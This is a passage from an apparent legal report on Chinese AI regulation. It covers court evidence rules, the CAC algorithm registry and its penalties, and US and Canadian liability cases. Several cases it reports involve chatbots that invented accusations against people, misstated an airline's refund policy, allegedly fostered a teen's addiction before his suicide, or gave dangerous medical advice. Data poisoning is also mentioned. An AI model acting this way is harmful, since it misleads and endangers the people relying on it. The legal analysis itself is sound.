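Outside copyright, the claimant still normally has to prove fault. A party that cannot collect evidence for objective reasons may ask the court to investigate or preserve it. If the other side controls documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, the judge may draw an adverse inference, which means accepting the claimant's account of their contents.

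Beijing News gives the example of a carmaker that holds the data from a crash. Suppose an injured passenger claims that the car failed to detect a lorry. If the carmaker has the sensor log and won't produce it, the judge can infer that the log supports the passenger. The newspaper suggests that such procedural rules can matter more than the rules on liability, though their value will depend on how courts use them.

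The rule might have changed the result for the Chengdu voice actor, whose opponent did not have to disclose its training data. Under the Opinion, a judge could ask for the data and draw a conclusion from an unjustified refusal. The judge might still find the request too broad or decide that the company had a good reason to refuse.

The rule is much weaker against a company that never kept records, since it has nothing to withhold. Missing records hurt a developer in a copyright dispute because it has to prove how its model works, but in a defamation case they could leave the victim unable to prove fault, unless the judge treated poor record-keeping as evidence of carelessness.

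Under Article 17, judges should guide the parties in producing evidence and use experts and technical investigators when a case depends on specialist questions. For evidence stored on a blockchain, judges should check whether the data were genuine before they were recorded, since a blockchain can also preserve false data.

The Opinion also regulates how parties use AI. People who prepare court documents with AI must disclose this and check the laws and cases cited. Those who fabricate evidence with AI face fines, detention or prosecution, depending on how serious the conduct is.

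### Relief for open-source developers

A court may find a developer not liable if it provides code modules free of charge under an open-source licence and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. In other open-source disputes, judges may reduce liability after weighing the type of licence, any restrictions on use, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, according to People's Court Daily. Shen defended this leniency, saying that open-source developers give their work away and cannot control what others later do with it.

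The scope of the relief is unclear. Its clearest form covers "code modules", but a complete model whose weights anyone can download is more than a module. Fang also considers the boundary between the exemptions for open and closed models too vague. The Opinion's test of whether the code is free also does not deal well with a company that publishes a free model mainly to attract customers for its paid version.

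Victims have a stronger reason to worry. Article 7 offers them little once people have downloaded a model, because notifying its developer cannot stop those copies from producing someone's face. If the user is also untraceable, the victim may have nobody to sue. The developer did, however, control the training data and the safeguards included before release. Judges can consider this through the factors on safety measures and disclosure, which is a good reason not to treat the licence alone as a defence.

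### The copyright questions left open

The Supreme People's Court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) mentions these open questions in its headline. Li Jian said that opinions had differed widely during drafting and that the courts needed more experience.

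The drafting group plans to guide lower courts through reference cases in the People's Court Case Database and answers on the question-and-answer platform before it writes a formal rule. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that the people who drafted the database's procedures rank reference cases below guiding cases but above all others. Higher courts can also take over lower-court cases that are likely to establish a rule.

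Until then, judges may continue to take different approaches, as the Hangzhou and Shanghai courts did on training. More judges will have to form their own view, since ordinary courts now hear new online copyright disputes.

The Opinion does not settle whether unlicensed training is itself unlawful, which also complicates the new rule on proof. A developer accused of copying must reveal where its training data came from. A developer that answers honestly may defeat the claim about a particular picture by showing that its model was not trained on the original, while admitting in the same evidence that it trained on thousands of other protected works.

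## The algorithm registry and its enforcement

The 2026 Opinion helps judges obtain records from developers. The CAC already has some of these records, because companies have had to file details of certain algorithms with it since March 2022. The public sees very little of what companies file. The CAC has mostly punished unlawful content and missing labels, and has relied largely on platforms' promises to address harm caused by recommender systems.

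### Who files, and when

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) require providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to file their algorithms. The rules don't define this phrase, but it roughly means that a service can influence what large numbers of people think or do. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces, even if a foreign company built the system.

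The 2022 rules set out four steps:

1. The company files through the CAC's online system within ten working days of starting the service.
2. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. It issues a filing number if the documents are complete, and otherwise refuses and gives its reasons.
3. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public information.
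4. It reports any change within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Under these rules, a news feed could run for 40 working days before it received a filing number. Pi and colleagues nonetheless describe the system as approval before launch, which is closer to how it works for generative AI. Some app stores will not list a new app without a filing number. The CAC also examines large models through a stricter procedure, in which its local offices repeatedly consult the developer and test the model. The researchers found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. In Beijing, filing a model took two months on average by February 2026, after the city began to guide companies individually, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

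A company that files an algorithm has to give the CAC three sets of information:

- **The company:** its business licence and the identity of its legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm.
- **The system:** its data sources, architecture and logic, with a security self-assessment on a CAC template.
- **The product:** its functions, monthly users, personalisation controls and protections for young people.

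The developer of a large model also submits its service agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A company that only calls another firm's filed model follows a simpler process and registers with the local CAC office instead. The operator of the Guangzhou website that generated images of Ultraman through another company's interface would probably register this way today.

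### Rules that build on the registry

The CAC has extended the registry several times. In January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" added software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. According to the law firm Han Kun, both the company that supplies the technology and the one that offers the service must file. In a case like the voice actor Yin's, the maker of the synthetic voice and the operator of the app might therefore both have to file.

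The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and led to the separate filing procedure for large models. A chatbot can need both an algorithm filing, which deals with what the service does to its users, and a large-model filing, which deals with the model's training data and safeguards.

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to attach a visible or audible notice to AI-generated content and to put a hidden label in the file's metadata so that other platforms can recognise it. Pi and colleagues describe how the CAC built these requirements into the existing filing procedure, so a company has to plan its labels before it gets a filing number.

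The newest rules cover AI that behaves like a person, such as companion apps, and took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's summary of the main prohibitions, a provider may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also may not exploit a user's illness or age to induce unreasonable spending. The rules give children and older people extra protection. A provider cannot reduce its responsibility by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

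These rules regulate how an app is designed, so the CAC can act against an addictive app without proving that it caused a particular user's illness. A user who sues would still have to prove that the app made them ill, although a breach of the rules should make it easier to show that the company was careless.

### How many have filed

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in the registry in November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative technology supplied to other businesses made up another 20%. The recommendation, ranking, search, filtering and dispatch systems that the CAC originally designed the registry for made up only about one entry in eight. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23) and Baidu (19).

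The CAC counts generative AI services separately. The table combines figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Cumulative total | Filed with the CAC | Registered with a local office |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

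Local registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while full filings grew by two-thirds. More of the growth now comes from products that run on another company's model, so the company that deals with the user may know little about how the model works.

Foreign products go through the same process. An announcement of 15 July 2026, carried by 新浪科技 as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), listed Apple Intelligence among seven phone-based services. Apple had released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. The filing requirement may not explain the whole delay, but it can hold a company up for far longer than the 30 working days in the 2022 rules suggest.

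### What a reader learns from DeepSeek's entry

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose language model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, had two entries in the algorithm registry by November 2025. The first appeared in the batch that the CAC published in June 2024. Like every entry, it lists the algorithm's name, category, company, product, main purpose and filing number.

The entry shows who is responsible for the system and which regulator has a file on it. It also showed, seven months before the launch that made DeepSeek famous, that the company was preparing a public product. The table compares the entry with what the filing rules require a company like DeepSeek to submit.

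| A user's question | Public entry | Submitted to the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs it? | Yes | Yes, with a named person responsible |
| What is it for? | Category and main purpose | Each function and how users reach it |
| What data does it use? | No | Data sources |
| How does it work? | No | Architecture and logic |
| What has the company done about the risks? | No | Security self-assessment |
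| How many people use it? | No | Monthly active users |
| Has it harmed anyone? | No | Not among the items a company must file |

The last row matters most to a possible claimant. Someone like the lawyer Li Xiaoliang, whom Baidu's search page described as a convicted criminal, would want to know whether the system had made the same mistake about other people. The filing describes a system and its planned safeguards, so even the CAC would have to learn of such mistakes from complaints, inspections or the press. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to link registers with incident reports, which would let a regulator trace a harm to a particular system.

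Until recently the entries were also hard to search, because the CAC released them in batches of Word documents that readers had to compile themselves. On 9 November 2026 it replaced its separate algorithm and blockchain systems with a single one that also covers generative AI and deep synthesis. According to the CAC's notice, companies and the public can look up filings there. This should make entries easier to find, but the notice includes no plan to publish more information about each algorithm.

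### How the UK's register differs

Pi and colleagues compared China's system with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They compared the two governments' public rules, guidance and templates on five points: aims, legal basis, scope, information required, and how it is published and updated. They then counted and classified the public entries.

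The researchers concluded that the Chinese and UK registers serve very different purposes. China's covers companies, requires detailed documents and can keep a product off the market, but publishes little. The UK's covers government and had roughly 80 publicly searchable records by 2025, each describing a tool's data, risks, human review and routes of appeal. Central government bodies have had to file since February 2024, but nobody verifies the records or penalises bodies that don't file.

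In 2022 two British police forces published an entry on a tool for predicting further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the entry, and the researchers knew only from other sources that the project was on hold. The entry gave the public far more information than a Chinese reader gets about DeepSeek, but some of it was out of date.

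The contrast partly reflects who has to file. Governments owe citizens an account of how they use power, while companies have trade secrets to protect, so a register of companies would probably publish less in any country. The registers also cover different systems. The UK register does not list TikTok's feed, and the Chinese rules that Pi and colleagues describe are aimed at companies, so China's register would not normally list a police force's risk tool.

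The study deliberately does not judge whether either system works. It relies on public documents, and the researchers could not observe how Chinese officials check submissions or whether they have the capacity to do so. Its description of the Chinese registry as a gatekeeper is therefore well supported as an account of the registry's design. The published lists contain only successful filings, so they do not show whether the CAC turns away unsafe systems.

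### Penalties for not filing

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose first phase targeted services that had not filed or registered their models. It also covered weak safety filters, missing labels and data poisoning, which means planting misleading material for AI systems to learn or repeat. According to Merits & Tree's summary of the CAC's results, published on 6 July, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and had nine open-source datasets taken down.

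The figure combines several kinds of breach, so it is not a count of products that lacked a filing. The Chinese term for the action taken, *chuzhi*, is broad and does not necessarily mean removal. The total includes agents, which users of some platforms can create in minutes, so a few platforms may account for many of them. The campaign shows that the CAC enforces the filing duty, but not how often companies break it.

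App stores do part of the enforcement. During the campaign, Huawei added a check on generative AI filings and labels to its store's review process. Such checks put the burden on a few companies that every app developer has to deal with, so officials don't have to find each unfiled app. The checks are less effective against services people use through a website or models they have already downloaded.

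### Penalties for content and labels

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the chat app Cat Box and the website Instant Dream AI. gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports that they had not labelled AI-generated content effectively. The local office summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the fault and issued warnings. The products were well known and ByteDance had 23 registry entries, so the CAC already knew about them and the problem was how they operated.

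The second phase of the AI campaign dealt with content. By 2 September the authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC's report gives seven groups of examples. Six concern accounts that published or promoted material such as fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, or versions of classic novels in which AI had altered the characters. The seventh concerns AI products whose agents had produced pornographic and other material harmful to children. If such a service refuses to make corrections, it faces a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure.

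Some of these cases involve the same wrongs that people take to court. An actress whose face appears in a fake advertisement can complain to the CAC, which may get the account closed within days at no cost to her. She would still have to sue the person behind the account or the platform to receive compensation. The CAC can also act for people who never find out that someone has copied them.

The heaviest penalties have also concerned content. In January 2026 an appeal court heard the case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornographic material, a case Merits & Tree lists as the first of its kind in China. Failure to file can also lead to criminal liability in extreme cases, according to Pi and colleagues.

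### Promises about harm to users

The CAC has taken a softer approach to recommender systems that treat users or workers badly. Its November 2024 campaign tried to get companies to follow the 2022 rules, which already covered the campaign's subjects. Those rules prohibit models that induce addiction and require companies to protect children and older people, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and protect the pay and rest of workers whom software assigns to jobs.

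In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the purpose, basic principles and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) lists Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi as the first to comply. Their statements appeared in a section of the regulator's WeChat account. The statements give the public more information than the registry's six items, but the companies wrote them themselves and could leave out important details. For example, a platform could truthfully state that its feed considers a user's interests and a video's popularity without revealing that popularity counts ten times as much.

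In May 2026 the CAC announced results from a campaign on "lifestyle" platforms, which sell services such as food delivery, taxis and travel. Fourteen platforms had introduced 63 improvements and made 139 commitments, according to technonode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules*. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency and algorithms that charge regular customers more. Meituan announced 13 measures, including better protection for delivery riders and changes to its rules on overtime and order allocation.

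Changes like Meituan's apply to every rider, while a judgment normally compensates only the person who sued. But riders cannot easily find out whether the company has kept its promise, because a rider who is still assigned too many orders cannot see the rule that caused it. Publishing average working hours before and after the change would give riders and regulators a way to check.

### Small fines and costly removals

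Under the 2022 rules, the authorities first warn a company that fails to file its algorithm and order it to correct the breach. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they must suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (US$14,400 at most). A company that used false documents to file loses its filing and, in serious cases, faces a fine in the same range. These fines apply only where no statute or higher regulation sets a penalty. In the case of Jianying, for example, the CAC also relied on the Cybersecurity Law.

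The maximum fine for not registering an algorithm is only about half of what the celebrity in the bookkeeping app case won, and a tiny fraction of Tencent's award against Douyin. Some local governments also pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, which is ten times the maximum fine.

Losing access to customers costs a company much more than the fine. For example, an app that earns 300,000 yuan a month loses 100,000 yuan in the first ten days of a suspension, which equals the maximum fine, and it keeps losing money until the regulator is satisfied. Suspending "information updates" suits a news feed, which can keep running with old articles, but it would presumably shut down a chatbot, which writes something new every time it answers.

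This makes the penalty for not filing severe for companies that depend on an app store and mild for others. It also makes officials' decisions about whether and when a service can resume more important than the fine. A large platform can probably recover from a short suspension, but a small developer may run out of money before its service resumes.

The 2022 rules also set their own fine for failing to file, inducing addiction or manipulating rankings. For breaches of the duties to children, older people, workers and customers who face unfair prices, they refer the authorities to other laws. The penalty for overworking delivery riders, for example, therefore depends on those laws.

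### Does filing help a company in court?

A company that has filed can argue that it took care. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou Internet Court took into account that the developer had completed the security assessment and filing for its model. Developers spend months answering a regulator's questions, so they have good reason to want courts to treat them differently from a competitor that ignored the law. Under Article 3 of the 2026 Opinion, a company's steps to prevent infringement are also relevant to fault.

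The argument against treating a registry filing as a defense is that it covers the system in general, not the specific event in a lawsuit. The platform in Tang's case relied on its filing, but the Beijing Internet Court could not connect the filing to the decision to hide Tang's post. Baidu had 19 registry entries by November 2025, and the Nanjing courts still held it liable for inventing a lawyer's conviction. Under the 2022 rules, officials issue a number once an algorithm's documents are complete, so the number alone is poor evidence that the system is safe.

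Courts could reasonably give more weight to a large-model filing than to an algorithm filing because a large-model filing includes testing, but only to the extent that the testing covered the harm in dispute. A list of blocked political terms does not show that a chatbot will not invent criminal records. The filing would be relevant evidence if the developer's test questions had included private individuals' names and the model had refused to accuse any of them. The court would need to see the questions and results, not just the filing number.

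A claimant might also use a missing filing as evidence of carelessness, just as the Guangzhou Internet Court used the interim measures to decide what precautions the Ultraman operator should have taken. But the claimant must also prove that the missing filing caused the harm, and missing a filing deadline does not itself make a chatbot give a false answer. The claim would be stronger if the filing process would have exposed the fault, for instance by requiring a complaint channel that the company never set up.

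The registry may be most useful to claimants as a source of evidence. A claimant is unlikely to obtain a company's file from the CAC, because officials must keep business secrets confidential. But the company has its own copy of the self-assessment, which a judge can ask for under the 2026 Opinion, and the company would find it hard to claim that the document never existed. This partly solves the problem of a defendant that has kept no records.

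### Safety or political control?

One view is that the registry mainly serves political control. Whether a company must file depends on its service's power to influence opinion or mobilise people, not on how badly the service could injure someone. The 2022 rules tell companies to promote "mainstream value orientation" and forbid them to use algorithms to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Large-model developers must hand over their lists of blocked words. The CAC's template for security self-assessments requires companies to explain how they govern content for five of the seven categories of algorithm, but to cover data security only for the two generative ones.

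On the other view, the same system protects people from ordinary harm. A list of blocked words can include instructions for suicide as well as the names of dissidents. Every category has to cover risk reduction and users' rights. The template for dispatch software requires an evaluation of the software's decisions, which matters to delivery riders, and providers of recommender systems have to explain how they keep content diverse. The rules on human-like AI address dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable users. During the 2026 campaign, the CAC highlighted a developer that blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software, which would count as a safety measure in any country.

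Both descriptions are accurate, and outsiders cannot tell which concern gets more of the officials' attention because officials do not publish the lists, test questions or reasons for refusing a filing. The filing requirement depends on a system's power to influence public opinion. A chatbot that writes poems for the public therefore has to file, but the registry does not clearly cover a hospital's internal dosing software, even though an error could kill a patient. Medical regulation may cover such software instead, but the algorithm registry alone is a poor guide to which AI systems in China are dangerous.

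The announced campaigns leave a similar gap. Neither phase of the 2026 campaign named unintentional factual errors by chatbots as a target, although data poisoning comes close. A user like Liang, to whom a chatbot described a college campus that didn't exist, could complain to the CAC under the 2022 rules, which let anyone report a breach. But the interim measures require only effective steps towards accuracy, so a developer with standard safeguards would probably have broken no rule, and the regulator could do little more for the user than the court did for Liang.

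## How common-law courts handle the same questions

Courts in the United States, England and Canada have heard disputes similar to those involving iQIYI, the Ultraman licensing company and Liang. Judges in these common-law countries have developed much of the law on civil wrongs through their rulings. American technology companies are also protected by a 1996 statute on online services and by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees free speech. Neither protection has a close equivalent in China. American judges therefore often have to decide whether a lawsuit may go ahead before considering whether the company was careless.

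### Is recommending content the platform's own act?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided (Farella Braun + Martel, *One Pending Supreme Court Case Could Change the Internet*). In an example from Brookings' *The Supreme Court and Social Media Platform Liability*, you can sue a neighbour who falsely tweets that you are embezzling from your employer, but a suit against Twitter will fail. In China, a platform loses its safe harbour if it ignores a valid notice, whereas Section 230 generally protects a platform even then.

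Section 230 does not cover copyright, so it would not have helped ByteDance against iQIYI. American copyright law has a safe harbour much like the Chinese one. But in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York held that a platform must know of specific infringing items before it loses that protection. iQIYI's letters, which helped it win in Haidian, did not include web addresses, so they would have carried less weight in the New York court.

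Section 230 matters most when recommended content injures someone. The leading case is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok's algorithm had placed the video on her "For You" page. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew its algorithm was sending such videos to children and that several had died. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

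The Third Circuit revived a mother's lawsuit against TikTok over a video it had recommended. Section 230 protects a company from claims about other people's content but not about its own speech. A few weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230. The mother could therefore sue over the recommendation, though not necessarily over TikTok's hosting of the video.

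The ruling went further than the Haidian court's by treating the recommendation as TikTok's own act rather than a contribution to what users did. But it decided much less about liability. ByteDance had to pay iQIYI, whereas Nylah's mother won only the chance to prove that TikTok was at fault and caused the death.

Both countries' courts distinguish between kinds of feed. The Third Circuit noted that TikTok's algorithm used age and other demographic details as well as online behaviour, and it left open how to treat an algorithm that responds only to what users do. It said TikTok might look more like a repository of other people's videos if Nylah had found the clip by searching. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court drew a similar line in 2024, holding that suggestions based on a user's behaviour are not "active" recommendation.

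Other American judges reject the Third Circuit's reasoning. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its opinion may conflict with earlier rulings from several federal appeals courts, including one holding that Facebook does not become the creator of content by sorting it with an algorithm. In 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed claims over the 2022 racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that the majority considered recommending content both a publishing activity under Section 230 and an editorial decision under the First Amendment.

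Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, took a third position in August 2026. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had asked him to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children. He refused because the companies had not shown that their feeds were "expressive", according to Techdirt's highly critical article *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). The feeds relied on software that predicted what users would find interesting.

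| Ruling | Is a personalised feed the platform's own expression? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 2024 | Yes | Section 230 does not stop the mother's claims |
| New York Appellate Division, 2025 | Yes | Section 230 and the First Amendment both protect the platforms |
| Federal trial court in San Jose, 2026 | Not shown so far | California may enforce its law against the companies while the case continues |

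*The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (Calvert 2026) argues that the Third Circuit confused two separate areas of law. Choosing what to publish can be protected expression without making each item the publisher's own speech. The objection is a good one, because a newspaper that prints a reader's letter exercises judgment but still publishes somebody else's opinion. The mother's best reply is that she is suing over the choice to send this video to a ten-year-old, but that choice was dangerous only because of what the video showed.

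The US Supreme Court has not settled the matter, and in October 2025 it declined two cases about Section 230 (Lancaster, 2025, *Supreme Court Declines To Address Section 230 in Two Cases*). In April 2026, two judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, wrote separately to argue for narrower protection of personalised algorithms, according to Calvert.

### Suing over the design of the feed

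Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's features, such as autoplay and endless feeds, instead of its content. In the first of these cases to reach trial, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages.

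In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would do the same. The companies repeatedly objected during the trial that the evidence was straying into content, so the distinction between design and content is likely to matter on appeal.

The next test trial in Los Angeles produced no verdict. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., blamed Meta and Snap for compulsive habits that began when they were about nine. Meta settled with both by 30 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled during jury selection.

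No publicised Chinese ruling has gone as far as the verdict in Kaley's case. Her lawyers had to show that the apps were a substantial factor in her illness, not its only cause. A Chinese claimant would have to persuade judges instead of a jury, probably without the company's internal records. The verdict is a single result, and an appeal court may still reverse it.

On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 against the Buffalo victims' families on causation, according to Peltz (2026), *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. The gunman had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online before he killed ten Black people at a supermarket. The families argued that the platforms promoted extreme content and encouraged compulsive use.

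The majority held that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable result of how Meta, YouTube and Reddit had designed their services, because the gunman's own crime broke the chain of causation. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the families had not identified those companies' addictive features. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the families' decisive loss came in an unsigned, six-paragraph opinion.

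A footnote in that opinion limits the decision to cases where the features harmed someone other than the claimant. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged addictive design, and expected that young users could link a platform's design to harm to their own mental health. A claim like Kaley's is therefore still possible in New York. Chinese claimants would face the same distinction, because a company's decisions are much more closely connected to an illness caused by a user's feed than to an attack the user later commits.

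### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

The Hangzhou Internet Court called Liang's chatbot a service and required proof of fault. A federal court in Florida had reached what looks like the opposite answer in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets users talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer began using it shortly after he turned 14 and later died by suicide. His mother sued the company and Google. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* summarises her claim that he had become addicted to the app.

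Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing among other things that software is not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes this argument, which would have left the mother with claims that require fault, such as negligence. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's response that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that the app is a product where a claim concerns its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check, for instance, would be part of the design, but a character's opinion would not.

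The judge also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that such early wins might either give claimants false hope or let their lawyers overrun the AI industry. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence or an appeal court reviewed the ruling that the app was a product.

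The Florida and Hangzhou rulings conflict less than their labels suggest. Liang complained of a false statement about a college campus, which in Florida would count as an idea or expression within the app. American courts have long refused to impose no-fault liability for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like an instrument. Liang's general chatbot resembles the book, unlike a dosing program in an infusion pump, which is closer to the charts.

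The Florida approach covers harm caused by an app's design, which the Chinese rulings have hardly addressed. An app can be dangerous even if everything its characters tell a user is true. In China, the CAC is mainly responsible for this risk under its rules on human-like AI, whereas an American claimant can seek compensation by arguing that the design itself was defective.

Companies that run chatbots may also get less protection from Section 230 than social media platforms do. The statute treats anyone who creates information, even in part, as a provider of that information, and a chatbot's model generates its own answers. The Nanjing courts reasoned similarly about Baidu's AI answer.

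Later American suits raise other versions of the claim. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges in a July 2026 suit that ChatGPT gave him false medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Liang had no such serious injury.

In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her medication. This theory compares the chatbot with a doctor, which avoids the question of whether it is a product or a service. The same month, the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.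 These suits show what claimants are arguing but are weak evidence of what courts will accept.

OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. The Buffalo ruling supports a similar argument about causation but does not bind a court in Florida. A judge there could also find that a chatbot that answers a gunman's questions is more directly connected to the crime than a feed of other people's posts.

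### Who answers for false output?

American and Chinese courts have converged most on this question. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit between a gun-rights foundation and a state official. ChatGPT stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation, though he had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

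Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia state trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It gave three independent reasons: OpenAI was not at fault, Walters had suffered no harm, and a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since he had received warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and couldn't open the document.

The finding on fault closely resembles the Hangzhou ruling. OpenAI produced evidence of its efforts to reduce false answers, and Walters did not show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The judge rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a system it knew would sometimes make things up. In her view, that would be no-fault liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Chinese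 defamation law does not use this test.

The Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang would have had a better case in Georgia than Walters did. Anyone who typed the same search could see Baidu's false answer about him. Li would probably count as a private figure and need to prove only negligence. He would still have trouble with the warnings, which the Georgia court weighed heavily.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* had the opposite outcome in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, rejected this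 argument because the chatbot was part of the website.

Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

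Liang would have failed the last two parts of this test because he checked the answer and lost nothing. The Zhenjiang customer whose AI app confirmed a nonexistent restaurant booking would come closer to passing, though someone who lost only an evening would have little to claim.

The type of chatbot also explains much of the difference. An airline knows its own fares and can check its chatbot's answers against a short list of policies. Customers use the chatbot to deal with that airline and expect accurate answers about its fares and policies. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list for every college, lawsuit and person, which is why the Hangzhou court did not expect the developer of the chatbot Liang used to check every answer.

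The Georgia and British Columbia decisions differ on how much checking a user must do. In the Georgia case, Riehl had a document he could read and a warning in front of him. In the British Columbia case, Moffatt had a link to the correct page in the same answer, and the tribunal still excused the failure to read it. The decisions are consistent if the user's duty to check is lighter when the company presents itself as the authority on the subject.

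### Who answers for copied output and training?

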